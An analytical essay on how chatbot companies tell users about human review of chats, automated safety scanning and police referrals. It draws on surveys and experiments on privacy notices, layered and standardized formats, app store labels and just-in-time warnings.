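The privacy policies of the leading chatbots take more than 20 minutes to read, according to *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, 2026). At 250 words a minute, that means at least 5,000 words, about twice the median that McDonald and Cranor found in 2008. ChatGPT has reached a billion monthly users, according to a Sensor Tower estimate cited in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. If each of them spent 20 minutes reading the policy once, the total would be about 333 million hours, or roughly 167,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

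This estimate is too low for anyone who wants to understand the monitoring, because it leaves out the help pages and OpenAI's separate accounts of moderation and referrals. If those took another 20 minutes to read, the total would double. Users would need more time to check what had changed whenever the company revised its terms.

Each user spends only her own 20 minutes, however many other users there are, so the size of the total doesn't show that reading is too much to ask. She also has only a few chatbots to read about, compared with the thousand or more websites in McDonald and Cranor's estimate.

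A better explanation for why users skip the terms is that they would gain so little from reading them. They can't negotiate the terms, or avoid human review by switching to a main competitor. They also can't learn from the documents how alarming a message has to be before someone reads it or calls the police, which is what they would most want to know. Skipping the terms is sensible for a person who mostly wants help with recipes. It is therefore hard to blame that person for not knowing what is in them, and shorter documents alone might not persuade many more people to read.

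### What users know about monitoring

Without reading any terms, people can learn from the news or a friend that companies review chats. Users who don't know about human review can't have consented to it, so it matters how many have heard of it.

Malki and colleagues provide the best evidence. They left privacy out of the study's title and description to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. They described ten scenarios and asked participants whether they had heard of each one, whether they thought it possible, and how much it concerned them. Three of the scenarios are relevant to monitoring or useful for comparison.

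| Scenario | Had heard of it | Thought it possible | Not at all or only slightly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on a user's chats | 75.8% | 99.1% | 73.9% |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 39.8% | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| The authorities use a person's chats as evidence in a criminal investigation | 46.4% | 93.4% | 54.0% |

Six in ten of these regular users had never heard of staff reading chats, but 91% thought it could happen once someone suggested it. Finding something possible is different from agreeing to it. Most hotel guests, if asked, would say that a cleaner could look through their suitcase, but they haven't given the cleaner permission, and most have never thought about it. A company might argue that the 91% matters more, because people who find human review so plausible can hardly claim to be shocked by it. Human review wouldn't astonish them,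 but the share who had heard of it, 40%, is a better guide to how many had it in mind when they signed up. Even 40% may be too high, since some of them probably heard about it afterwards.

The figures for concern are more favorable to the companies. About half the participants had little or no concern about staff reading chats, while a quarter were quite or very concerned. A third had no concern about the authorities using chats. Many users might agree to some monitoring if a company explained it to them, though this is only a guess.

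A more recent survey by DuckDuckGo found even less awareness, but the company has an interest in the result because it sells private access to chatbots and recommends its product on the same page. *Survey* covered 1,944 US adults in June 2026, including people who don't use AI. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo also asked about five other facts, including that employees can review chats, and 43% of respondents knew none of the six. About a third of self-described active AI users knew none.

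DuckDuckGo doesn't give a separate figure for how many people knew about employees reading chats. But if 43% of adults knew none of the facts, at most 57% can have known this one, and among active users at most about two-thirds. The real numbers are probably much lower, because many of those people will have known one of the other facts instead.

Neither survey asked whether people know that a company may contact the police on its own initiative, as one reportedly did in the Florida case. This differs from responding to a subpoena, when the police already have a suspect and come to the company for evidence. No published survey seems to have measured how many users know that companies can do this. Researchers have paid more attention to whether users know about training. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) asked British users whether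 they knew that companies train on their chats and that they could opt out.

In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (March 2026), a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, some participants said unprompted that they feared their conversations about abortion would be flagged by a chatbot or subpoenaed by the government. Others did not know how companies handle chats or had mistaken beliefs about it. The paper also states that there is "no evidence" that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT engage in "proactive surveillance". That may be true of surveillance aimed at abortion, but it is wrong as a general statement about ChatGPT, because OpenAI scans conversations for signs of violence. Ordinary users can hardly be expected to know about this scanning if researchers who study chatbot privacy can miss it.

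The much-quoted finding that 76% of participants did not understand the basics of privacy risks is less reliable evidence of users' ignorance. It comes from *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which had only 41 participants, mostly students and staff from computer science circles whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts. It is also unclear what the 76% measures. In the detailed results, the matching number seems to be the share of participants who took no more than one step to protect their privacy while using chatbots, which people may do even if they understand the risks.

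In the experiment, participants answered personal questions on a form and in a conversation with a chatbot. Their answers to the chatbot were on average more than 50% longer than those on the form and contained more detail than the questions required, even though the participants had just read an information sheet about how their data would be handled.

Knowing about monitoring may not help much if people forget it while they type. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT to draft emails, summarize text and search long documents. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the material, and asked the students to think aloud without telling them that the study was about privacy. The students concentrated on the tasks and showed little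 concern for the personal details until a later session, when a panel pointed them out. Ten students handling invented data can't show how people treat their own secrets, but a user who is on a deadline or very upset probably isn't thinking about a policy she accepted two years ago.

### Whether it matters to users that someone asked

The surveys so far show that many users don't know about human review. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied how much users would mind if they had known, or if the company had asked them first. In the study, 300 American ChatGPT users each judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared that user's ChatGPT conversations with another organization.

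The researchers randomly varied seven details of the scenarios, including who received the chats (a hospital, a big tech company or a government agency, for example), the purpose, and whether names and other identifying details had been removed. In some scenarios the user had been asked for consent in advance, in others she had only been informed that her data was collected, and in the rest nobody had told her. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

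Participants rated sharing chats about 4 points less appropriate when the user was not informed than when the user was asked for consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by 2 points, and failing to anonymize the conversations lowered it by a little over 1. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. Participants rated sharing their chats to fight terrorism about the same as sharing them to improve the user's experience with AI.

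Participants cared whether the user knew, but they didn't seem to care whether anyone had asked her permission. Their ratings for informing her and for asking her differed by less than half a point, well within the margin of error. If users in general think this way, a company could do about as well by telling people plainly that it monitors chats as by asking for their consent.

That conclusion calls for caution because the scenarios stated that the user had been asked for consent, but not that she had agreed. They were also about sharing chats with outside organizations, while most human review happens inside the company or among its contractors. People who judge 30 similar paragraphs in a row may also settle on one rating and stop noticing the details, which would make the recipient and the purpose look less important than they are. It is hard to believe that people see no difference between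 sharing chats with a hospital and sharing them with an insurance company.

The effects were also small compared with the general disapproval. Appropriateness ratings averaged 37.6, below the neutral midpoint of 50. Even in the baseline scenario, in which the user had been asked in advance and identifying details had been removed, the estimated rating was only about 41. Better procedure reduced disapproval slightly but did not make the sharing acceptable to participants on average. The same participants, on average, disagreed that their chats would stay private, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

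### Relying on the few who read

There is evidence that hardly anyone reads the terms, but economists argue that only a few people need to. If a few careful customers compare terms and avoid the bad ones, companies will improve their terms to keep those customers, and everyone else will benefit. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) developed this idea in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*.

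A company makes more money with fair terms than harsh ones if enough customers read the terms and would leave over harsh ones. Let m be its profit per customer on fair terms, g the extra profit per customer it could make on harsh terms, and r the share of customers who read the terms and would leave if they were harsh. Harsh terms bring in (1 − r)(m + g) for each original customer, because the readers leave. Fair terms are therefore more profitable if r is greater than g / (m + g). If the company makes $10 per customer on fair terms and could make another $1 on harsh terms, the threshold is one customer in eleven, or about 9%.

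If only two customers in a thousand read the terms, as in the software study, they would protect the rest only against terms worth about two cents to a company with that $10 profit. Chatbot users may be better informed. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 26.1% of participants had learned about a chatbot's handling of data from blogs or forums, and half of these hadn't read the policy. That half and the participants who said they had read the policy together make up somewhat more than a third of the sample. Even if the true share were a third of that, it would be enough to protect the rest in the example.

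People who read the terms put pressure on a company only if they act on what they learn. Just 15 of the 211 participants had opted out of training, although 61 knew they could. Opting out takes a minute, while switching to another chatbot takes longer and means giving up familiar features.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for their mental health, found that several participants had picked Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic stated at the time. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. It then began training on them unless users opted out, and started storing chats for much longer if users did not opt out. Users who had chosen Claude for its earlier policy had to notice the change and opt out to keep their chats from being used for training.

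The argument also assumes that a company offers everyone the same terms because it can't tell who will read them, but chatbot companies largely can. King and colleagues found that they typically exclude business customers' chats from training but train on consumers' chats by default. Businesses have lawyers who read contracts and enough money at stake to reject terms they dislike. By giving them separate terms, a company can satisfy its most careful readers without improving the terms for people with free accounts.

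Journalists, researchers and regulators are a more plausible substitute for the ordinary reader, because they can publicize what they find or impose penalties. In 2025, after a public backlash, OpenAI dropped a feature that had let search engines index chats users had shared. Mireshghallah and Li describe how European authorities made the social network X delete data that it had unlawfully used over several months of 2024 to train its chatbot, Grok. The order protected only European users.

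Outsiders can also only criticize what they can see. They can object that a policy is vague, as Christakis, and King and colleagues, have done, but they can't judge an unpublished threshold for calling the police or an undisclosed error rate. The public also doesn't always want the same things from monitoring as users do. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced criticism for reporting too little. Such pressure can make a company more open and careful, but it can also lead the company to report more users, including some who never knew that anyone was reading their conversations.

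## Short, layered and standardized notices

A layered notice could state a company's main points about monitoring in 50 words and link to the other 5,000. According to *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009), the law firm Hunton & Williams popularized the idea, and Microsoft, IBM and Procter & Gamble were using it by 2005. Richard Thomas, then the UK's information commissioner, called for layered policies after research in which nearly 75% of participants said they would read better-designed privacy policies. People are poor judges of what they would read, but a layered notice could work even if they never click a link, provided the short part contains what they need.

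### What belongs in the first layer

European data protection authorities recommend layered notices in their guidance on the GDPR's transparency rules. They want the first layer to state who is using the data and why, and what rights the person has. It should also cover what will affect the person most and anything that might surprise them, so that they can understand the consequences from this layer alone. The company should show it when it collects the data, for instance while the user fills in a sign-up form.

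The links lead to everything else the GDPR requires, such as the legal basis and how long the company keeps the data. Readers should be able to see from the first layer where to find each detail, without clicking through page after page, and the layers must not contradict each other. The authorities also want the whole text available in one place. A policy spread over several documents, like OpenAI's, does not meet this expectation unless the company also publishes the documents together.

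This guidance suggests that the first layer of a chatbot's privacy notice should mention human review and referrals. Most of the users Malki and colleagues surveyed had never heard of staff reading chats, and few things a chatbot company does could affect a user more than a call to the police. The authorities acknowledge that the GDPR requires notices to be both complete and brief. They hope layering will reconcile the two, but that depends on whether people follow the links.

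### Looking up a fact

McDonald and colleagues tested this in late 2008 with 749 internet users. They took the privacy policies of six companies, replaced each company's name with "Acme", and showed each participant one policy as the full text, a layered version, or a standardized report from a tool called Privacy Finder, which describes a company's practices in bullet points with mostly fixed wording. Participants could look at the policy while they answered questions such as whether Acme could use their phone number for telemarketing.

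Only three of the policies had a layered version, and the researchers wrote O'Reilly's themselves. The table gives the percentage of participants who correctly answered questions about those three policies.

| Question | Company | Full policy | Layered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | Microsoft | 96% | 86% |
| | IBM | 86% | 69% |
| | O'Reilly | 100% | 80% |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | Microsoft | 33% | 18% |
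| | IBM | 29% | 19% |
| | O'Reilly | 93% | 92% |
| Can the company use your number for telemarketing? | Microsoft | 41% | 16% |
| | IBM | 42% | 33% |
| | O'Reilly | 26% | 34% |

People mostly did worse with the layered policies. Each group had only about 50 people, so O'Reilly's small advantage on telemarketing may be chance. The 92% on the marketing list is more informative. O'Reilly's first layer included the opt-out text, and people found it there as easily as in the full policy. When the first layer lacked the answer, few people seem to have gone on to the full text.

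Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have produced about 33% correct, well above Microsoft's 16% on telemarketing. Many participants presumably found nothing about phone calls in the first layer and concluded that the company didn't make them or that the policy didn't cover them. A chatbot user who finds no mention of the police in a short notice could make the same mistake. She might also feel well informed, since participants rated the layered policies slightly easier to understand than the other formats. McDonald and colleagues concluded that unless one page can cover every topic users care about, a layered notice "effectively hides information and reduces transparency".

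On the hardest question, about telemarketing, 61% answered correctly with Privacy Finder, compared with 39% with the full policies, probably because Privacy Finder was the only format that made a company disclose whether it telemarkets. The same advantage could explain the results for the privacy "nutrition label" that Patrick Kelley and colleagues tested in 2010, a table with types of data along one side and uses of the data along the other. IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*, a summary from an American graduate research program, describes an online study in which 789 people used this table, one of two shorter variants, a full policy or a layered one. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023) summarizes research on the label as showing that people found a website's practices faster and more accurately with it than in ordinary prose.

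A similar table for chatbots could have a row for each group that might see a chat, including staff, contractors, relatives and the police. Readers would be more likely to notice an empty cell in the police row than a paragraph that didn't mention the police.

### When nobody tells people to look

The participants in these studies had questions to answer, unlike people who sign up for a chatbot. An experiment by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton (2016), reported in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, came closer to the situation of chatbot users. They had a market research firm run a survey about risky sexual behavior. The cover story, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, was that the answers would help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, respondents saw one of six versions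 of a privacy notice with the same terms. One version followed all the recommended practices for clear notices, such as informative titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and another followed none. A control group saw a blank screen.

The clearer versions of the notice had little or no effect on what respondents understood, what they expected their rights to be or how much they revealed. The terms were alarming, since they allowed the researchers to sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. Chilton told a conference that "people were very pleased with our policy," but the control group, which hadn't seen a policy, was also pleased.

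Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, and he and his coauthor expected readers to distrust a result that agreed with him. They therefore circulated a draft of the paper before they had any data, which makes it harder to accuse them of adjusting the design to fit the conclusion.

Another experiment found that a notice can change what people reveal. Epstein and Zankich (2022), in *The surprising power of a click requirement*, asked 1,500 people, mostly Americans, whether they had done any of 25 illegal, immoral or controversial things in the past three years. Participants who saw no warning admitted to an average of 10.8. A standard statement that using the site meant agreeing to its terms of service did not change the average significantly (10.1). A short paragraph explaining that the site would record their answers and IP address, and might share them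 with companies or government agencies, reduced the average to 8.4.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because Epstein and Zankich chose the 25 questions, from a pool of 100, on which warnings made the most difference. The effect also doesn't show that people understood the warning. Another group saw only the uninformative line about the terms but had to click to confirm that they had read and agreed to them. Their average was 8.1, about the same as with the explicit warning, so having to click seems to have made people wary without informing them. Of the 1,200 people who could open the terms, 7.3% did.

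Much of the conflict between these experiments comes from what they measured. A good format helps people who are looking for a fact but does little for people who aren't, because clearer sentences can't inform someone who skips them. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's results do conflict with Epstein and Zankich's on what people reveal. Placement may partly explain this, since Epstein and Zankich put a single paragraph directly above the questions. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents also believed they were helping medical research, which gave them a reason to be frank. Chatbot users have a stronger reason, because they want an answer to their own problem, so a warning might deter them less than it deterred people filling in a questionnaire.

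Consent depends most on what users understand without being prompted. A notice that is easy to search helps the few people who look things up, including journalists. Whether people reveal less is a poor measure of understanding, because someone may know exactly who can read her chats and not mind.

### Labels in app stores

App stores have tried short notices on a large scale. Apple has required a privacy label for every new or updated app since December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Developers fill in a standard form, and the store displays the result on the app's download page.

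Lin and colleagues interviewed 24 American phone owners in August 2022, when Apple's privacy labels were more than a year and a half old. Six remembered seeing a label before. When the interviewers asked where they would look to find out what data an app collects, two of the 12 iPhone users mentioned the labels and none of the 12 Android users did. Most participants opened the detailed version after the interviewer told them to click around, but most Android users missed important information because they had to tap an entry to unfold it. Eight of the 24 wrongly thought that Apple or Google had written the labels.

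Labels affect some choices. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research in which labels listing sensitive data reduced demand for the app. This gives developers a reason to leave things out, and many labels are incomplete. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels of 6,051 Android apps with the apps' privacy policies. About a third of the entries did not match, mostly because the label omitted something in the policy.

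They also found at least one inconsistency in over 90% of apps, but many of these could be errors by the language model they used to read the policies. They made 28 comparisons per app, so if the model got only 5% of them wrong, about three-quarters of perfectly consistent apps would appear to have an inconsistency. Studies of what apps actually do are better evidence. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their practices on the label.

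Some developers may not know what data their own apps collect. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found that false denials were much less common for data the developer collected directly than for data collected by other companies' code inside the app. A chatbot company can hardly claim not to know about its own monitoring. But a false notice about monitoring would be harder for outsiders to expose, because researchers can intercept the data that leaves a phone but can't see whether a contractor has opened a chat.

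A label can also mislead while following the rules. Lin and colleagues explain that data sent to a service provider doesn't count as "shared" on Google's labels. Contractors who review chats for a chatbot company would normally be service providers, so the company could correctly state that it shares no messages with third parties even though contractors read them. It would still have to declare that it collects the messages.

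### Google's warning to Gemini users

Of the five chatbots Christakis compared, only Gemini had a prominent warning about human review. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks users not to enter confidential information "that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". This wording is effective because it gets people to imagine a stranger reading their message and leaves the classifiers and review procedures to other paragraphs.

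Google's wording was broader in March 2025, when it also warned against entering "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", confidential or not. The current page has similar wording further down, but there it applies only if a setting called Keep activity is on. Turning the setting off stops reviews meant to improve the service, but not those done for safety. Google states in the next paragraph that even with the setting off, or in a temporary chat, it still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". A reader who stops before that paragraph would naturally conclude that nobody reads her chats if she turns the setting off.

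The warning is therefore least useful to people who want to know about safety monitoring. It doesn't say that staff and contractors read only a subset of chats, how long Google keeps the reviewed ones, or what might happen to the user afterwards. It also omits a protection: Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Safety cases must involve more than this, since someone at the company has to be able to identify an account to suspend it.

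The advice is also hard to follow. Someone who wants to know whether a rash is serious has to describe it. Taking the warning literally would make the chatbot much less useful to her, but if she ignores it, Google can say it warned her.

### A first layer in 60 words

Suppose a company monitors chats in roughly the way OpenAI does and allows itself 60 words to tell users about it. It might write:

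> Software scans every chat for signs of danger or misuse. Our staff or contractors may read flagged chats and your earlier ones. We may close your account or, if someone seems to be in danger, contact the police or a relative. You can't turn this off, and we may keep flagged chats after you delete them.

That is 56 words, and it covers the practices most likely to surprise people. Under the European guidance, the first layer would also need the company's name and the user's rights, which would have to go in a separate line. The draft still leaves out a good deal that a user might want to know:

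- how alarming a message has to be before someone reads it, and before someone calls the police
- how often the software flags harmless chats
- whether a threat to property counts as danger
- whether reviewers can see the user's name
- whether the police would get one sentence or months of conversation
- how long the company keeps flagged chats, and the safety scores attached to them
- whether it tells users that someone has read their chats
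- how to appeal, and whether an appeal can do anything once the police are involved

A company could answer most of these questions on a linked page. The page can include the thresholds or the error rate only if the company is willing to publish them, and shortening the notice doesn't make the company more willing.

Some of the draft's omissions could mislead users. From "if someone seems to be in danger", a user might infer that a joke about burning down an empty garage would never reach the police, although Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. Adding "or property" would bring the draft to 58 words. The next addition would require a cut, most obviously the last sentence, "You can't turn this off". Without that sentence, users could make the same mistake about this company's settings that Google's page could lead them to make about Keep activity.

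The company could test which version works by trying them on users, as the European authorities suggest. It could show the draft to half of its new users and the usual link to the other half. A week later, without warning, it would ask both groups whether anyone at the company might read their chats and whether it might contact the police. If both groups answered much the same way, the company would have reproduced Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result and couldn't claim that the 56-word notice had informed anyone.

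## Notices shown at the moment they matter

Even if a new user can still repeat most of the 56-word notice a week after reading it, she may not write anything alarming for another two years, and by then she is unlikely to have the notice in mind. A just-in-time notice appears when it is relevant, for instance when a user is about to disclose something sensitive. Similarly, a map app on a phone asks for a person's location when it first needs it, and the person can usually see why.

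### Timing, channel, form and control

In *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (2015), Schaub, Balebako and colleagues reviewed research on notices and sorted a designer's decisions into timing, channel, form and control. They think people ignore privacy policies because the policies are neither usable nor useful. In Campus Technology's *Research* (2016), Schaub calls a privacy policy "a starting point" rather than an effective notice.

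Slides from a later talk by Schaub (2019) list six options for when to show a notice. A chatbot company could show its notice on the sign-up page, just before a user sends a message about suicide, or when the context changes, such as when she first uses the chatbot for work. It could also repeat the notice once a year, keep a line permanently under the text box, or put the notice on a page for people who look for it.

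The chat window is the primary channel for notices, and email or text message is secondary. Public notices, like signs about video cameras, reach people who don't use the product. The wife and mother-in-law of the man who confides in a chatbot about his headaches will never see a notice in his chat window, so only a public one could reach them. Someone talking to a chatbot while driving would need to hear the notice rather than read it.

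Control concerns how the notice relates to the user's choice. A blocking notice makes users respond before they can continue, a non-blocking one lets them ignore it, and a decoupled one puts the choice elsewhere, such as on a settings page. Feng, Yao and Sadeh's *A Design Space for Privacy Choices* sets out a companion scheme for the choices themselves, because designers had much less guidance on those. Safety monitoring is an awkward case because users generally can't switch it off. They can still control what they type, but a notice can help them with that only if it appears before they press send.

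### How timing affects attention

In 2009 Serge Egelman, Janice Tsai, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti published a laboratory experiment in which people shopped online and saw ratings of how well each shop protected their privacy. Some participants saw the ratings next to the search results, and others saw them only after clicking through to a shop. Those who saw the ratings earlier were more willing to pay extra for privacy. Timing had less effect on people who looked at several shops before buying. Participants also paid more attention to the ratings when buying something they would rather keep private.

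In 2015, Rebecca Balebako, Schaub and others tested whether the timing of a privacy notice affects how well people remember it. Participants played a history quiz app, either in a web survey or on their own phones. The notice appeared in the app store, when the app started, during the game or after it. After a distraction or a delay, the researchers asked participants what the notice had said. People who had seen it during the game remembered it significantly more often than people who had seen it in the store. The researchers then tested improved store notices, which people remembered better than the original store notice but not as well as the one shown during the game.

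The shoppers did better with an early notice and the quiz players with a later one, but these results are compatible. A shopper has to choose a shop, so a rating shown after she has chosen one comes too late. The quiz players had no such choice to make, and in the app store they were presumably thinking about whether they wanted a quiz. People on a sign-up page are probably thinking about whether they want the service in the same way. For a chatbot, the best moment for a notice seems to be during use, but before the user sends the message.

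*Bolder is Better*, by Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, describes an experiment with short notices in an invented fitness app. Participants thought they were judging how easy the app was to use. The researchers varied how conspicuous the notices were and how risky the practices in them sounded, then asked what people remembered. They concluded that bolder notices work better. *Informing Users* (2022) reports two online experiments, with 515 and 765 participants, on notifications about the possible consequences of sharing things on social networks. How well these worked appeared to depend on timing, content and layout.

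### How quickly a notice wears off

Remembering a notice doesn't guarantee that a person will act on it. *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), by Idris Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, showed this in an experiment with students at Carnegie Mellon University. NDTV's *Web privacy and how consumers let down their guard* describes the experiment, in which students rated their professors and answered questions about cheating. The researchers told some of them that only other students would see their answers, and told the rest that faculty would too. As one would expect, the first group was more forthcoming.

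The researchers then repeated the experiment with other students, but between the explanation and the questions, they asked whether the student would like to sign up for information from a college network. This removed most of the difference between the groups. In exit interviews, the students could still state the rules about who would see their answers, so they hadn't forgotten them. Acquisti explained that "you kind of pay less attention to it". *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013), a companion article, warns that simple misdirections can mute the effect of transparency, and its title suggests how brief a delay can be enough.

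A warning at the top of a conversation may appear dozens of messages before the user discloses anything sensitive, and each reply in between gives the user something else to think about, often by ending with a question. A notice about human review would probably have to appear next to the text box at the moment of sending to have much effect on what the user writes.

In another of Adjerid's experiments, people judged a notice by comparison with what came before, even when the actual risk was the same. A company that announced "fewer of our staff can now read your chats" might therefore get franker messages than a competitor that had always let the same number of staff read chats.

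These findings cast more doubt on whether notices make people cautious than on whether people who see them have consented. The students knew who would read their answers, so on most accounts they had agreed to it, even if knowing this had little effect on them. A just-in-time notice could make consent better informed without stopping people from writing things they later regret.

### Banners and habits

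People who see the same kind of notice repeatedly learn to dismiss it. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell demonstrated this in *Trained to Accept?* (2010), a field experiment that showed versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons emphasizing that the decision was voluntary made people less likely to agree, apparently because they made the dialog look less familiar. Users of a privacy tool presumably care about privacy more than most people do, so indifference is a poor explanation for why they accepted. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites the experiment among many field and laboratory studies in which users routinely ignored notices.

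*(Un)informed Consent* (2019), by Christine Utz and colleagues, describes three experiments on cookie banners with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors interacted most with banners at the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when the choice was yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting a button or ticking boxes in advance also strongly affected their choices. The researchers estimated that if websites left the boxes unticked, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party cookies.

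A chatbot company that showed a monitoring notice with a "Continue" button could raise or lower the share of people who pressed it by changing the design, so that share would be a poor measure of how many users accept monitoring. If the company showed a blocking notice before every sensitive message, at least the users who often discuss sensitive things would within weeks start dismissing it without reading it, as people often do with cookie banners.

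Offering users a choice can even make them less careful. NDTV describes another of Acquisti's experiments, a survey about stealing, lying and drug use. When the researchers told students that they would publish the answers, only 15% answered all ten questions. When they asked for permission to publish, nearly twice as many answered all ten. They also asked some students for permission to publish their age, sex and country of birth alongside the answers, which made them easier to identify, and all of them agreed. Being asked seems to have reassured the students, even though the risk was no smaller.

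### Warnings inside chatbots

Social networks had pre-send warnings long before chatbots did. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues developed three prompts that encouraged Facebook users to think about the content and context of a post before publishing it. Nezhad and colleagues describe similar tools for chatbots, including Rescriber, which finds personal information in a message and offers to remove it or make it vaguer, and Casper, which replaces identifying details with placeholders and warns about sensitive topics. A third tool, CLEAR, summarizes the relevant parts of the chatbot's privacy policy and uses a language model to explain what could go wrong.

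Nezhad and colleagues tested a panel on ten computer science students. It appeared after a student pressed send but before the message left the browser. The panel listed the names, addresses, social security numbers and other identifiers in the message, and offered to delete them, swap them for fake ones or, for addresses and birth dates, make them less exact. The student could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged. The researchers left health and financial details unflagged to see whether students looked for those themselves.

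In the first session, without the panel, the students mostly ignored the personal details. In the second, three students used the panel to anonymize everything it flagged, five anonymized some of it, and two sent the flagged details unchanged. After seeing the panel at least once, four students also began removing details by hand before sending. Students mostly kept details that they thought the chatbot needed for the task.

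The students did much less about sensitive details that the panel left out. Five noticed or suspected some, such as a bank account number, but only one of them searched for these and removed them. Any warning that appears only some of the time has this drawback, because people may assume a message is safe when no warning appears. One student stopped anonymizing altogether after opting out of training and switching off the chatbot's memory, reasoning that the company would "lose a lot of money" if it broke its promise. But opting out of training doesn't stop staff from reading a flagged chat.

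The experiment is small, and the panel always came in the second session, so practice could explain some of the change. It is still decent evidence that a well-placed prompt gets people to stop and think, which the documents linked at sign-up rarely do.

Safety monitoring would need a different trigger, however, because the message "my manager is going to regret it" contains no name or number for such a panel to catch. To warn that user, the company would have to run its danger classifier before he sent the message and show him the result, which would reveal part of the threshold that companies do not disclose.

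A warning tied to sensitive topics has the opposite problem, because it would appear nearly all the time. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one language model play users with realistic health profiles and another play the chatbot. They told the simulated users to treat personal information as private and to stay vague when something felt too sensitive. A separate model could still infer at least one sensitive mental health fact from 239 of the 240 conversations, and exposure wasn't concentrated in the longer conversations or among the most distressed users. The conversations were synthetic, but their overall level of disclosure was similar to that in real counseling transcripts. If people reveal this much without making any one obvious disclosure, it is hard to say which message should trigger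 the warning.

### A trial of a monitoring notice

Trials of privacy panels measure whether people remove personal details, but a trial of a monitoring notice should measure whether people know who may read their chats and whether the notice drives away those who need help.

A company could add a third group to the trial of the 56-word notice, in which some new users would see the notice and others the usual link. The third group would see the notice and, whenever the software detected talk of suicide or violence in a message, a one-line reminder before they sent it. The company would ask people in each group what they had understood and compare how many had raised suicide over a month. It would also count how many people in the third group abandoned the message when the reminder appeared.

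The trial would have to be very large. If one user in a thousand raised suicide during the month, a group of a million would include about 1,000 such users. Chance alone would typically make two groups of that size differ by about 45 (the square root of 2,000), so a 10% fall, from 1,000 to 900, would be only just big enough to detect reliably. Only a company with many millions of users could run the trial, and it would have to use its own monitoring to count the users who raised suicide.

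A fall wouldn't prove that the reminder had done harm, since some of the people who fell silent might have called a friend instead. The company would need to follow up with volunteers to find out. It would also need an independent ethics board to approve the trial and stop it early if necessary, because some of those people could be in danger.

### Four moments to tell a user

A company can tell users about monitoring at several points, and each leaves them with different decisions to make.

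| When the company tells the user | What the user can still decide |
|---|---|
| At sign-up | Whether to open an account and what to use it for |
| When a topic turns sensitive | Whether to send the message, reword it or seek help elsewhere |
| When a chat goes to human review | What to write next |
| After the review | Whether to complain, correct a misunderstanding or leave |

A notice at sign-up has few drawbacks. It puts off few people who will need help, because most aren't in trouble yet, and a would-be attacker learns nothing from it that he couldn't learn from the news. But people are least attentive at sign-up, and they may have forgotten the notice by the time it applies to them.

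A warning shown when the topic turns sensitive is far more useful to the user and far riskier. Someone who is thinking about suicide may close the window when she reads that staff could see her message and call the police, and she may have nobody else to tell. In Epstein and Zankich's survey, an explicit warning reduced admissions by about a fifth, but people in distress could react more or less strongly. The company could offer help first and mention human review more gently, but it would then be playing down the facts to the people they affect most.

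The same warning gives a person planning an attack a reason to stop typing. He can rephrase his questions or switch to a model on his own computer, and the company loses a sign of danger it might have acted on. But some people who threaten someone in a chat don't mean it. A line such as "We may report threats to the police" might have stopped the men in San Francisco and South Korea from pressing send. Whether such warnings would make people safer overall depends on how many serious attackers reveal their plans to chatbots and would stop doing so if warned.

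Companies also shouldn't assume that a warning shifts responsibility to the user. Christakis cites the European data protection authorities' taskforce on ChatGPT, which holds that a company can't pass its own compliance duties to users by telling them they are responsible for what they type. Christakis also argues that warnings can't solve the problem while the product keeps encouraging people to confide, and instead proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. In this mode, staff would never read randomly sampled chats and would review others only in exceptional, documented cases. Automated checks for imminent self-harm could continue. If a company offered this mode when a conversation turned to health, users could get more privacy without having to drop the subject.

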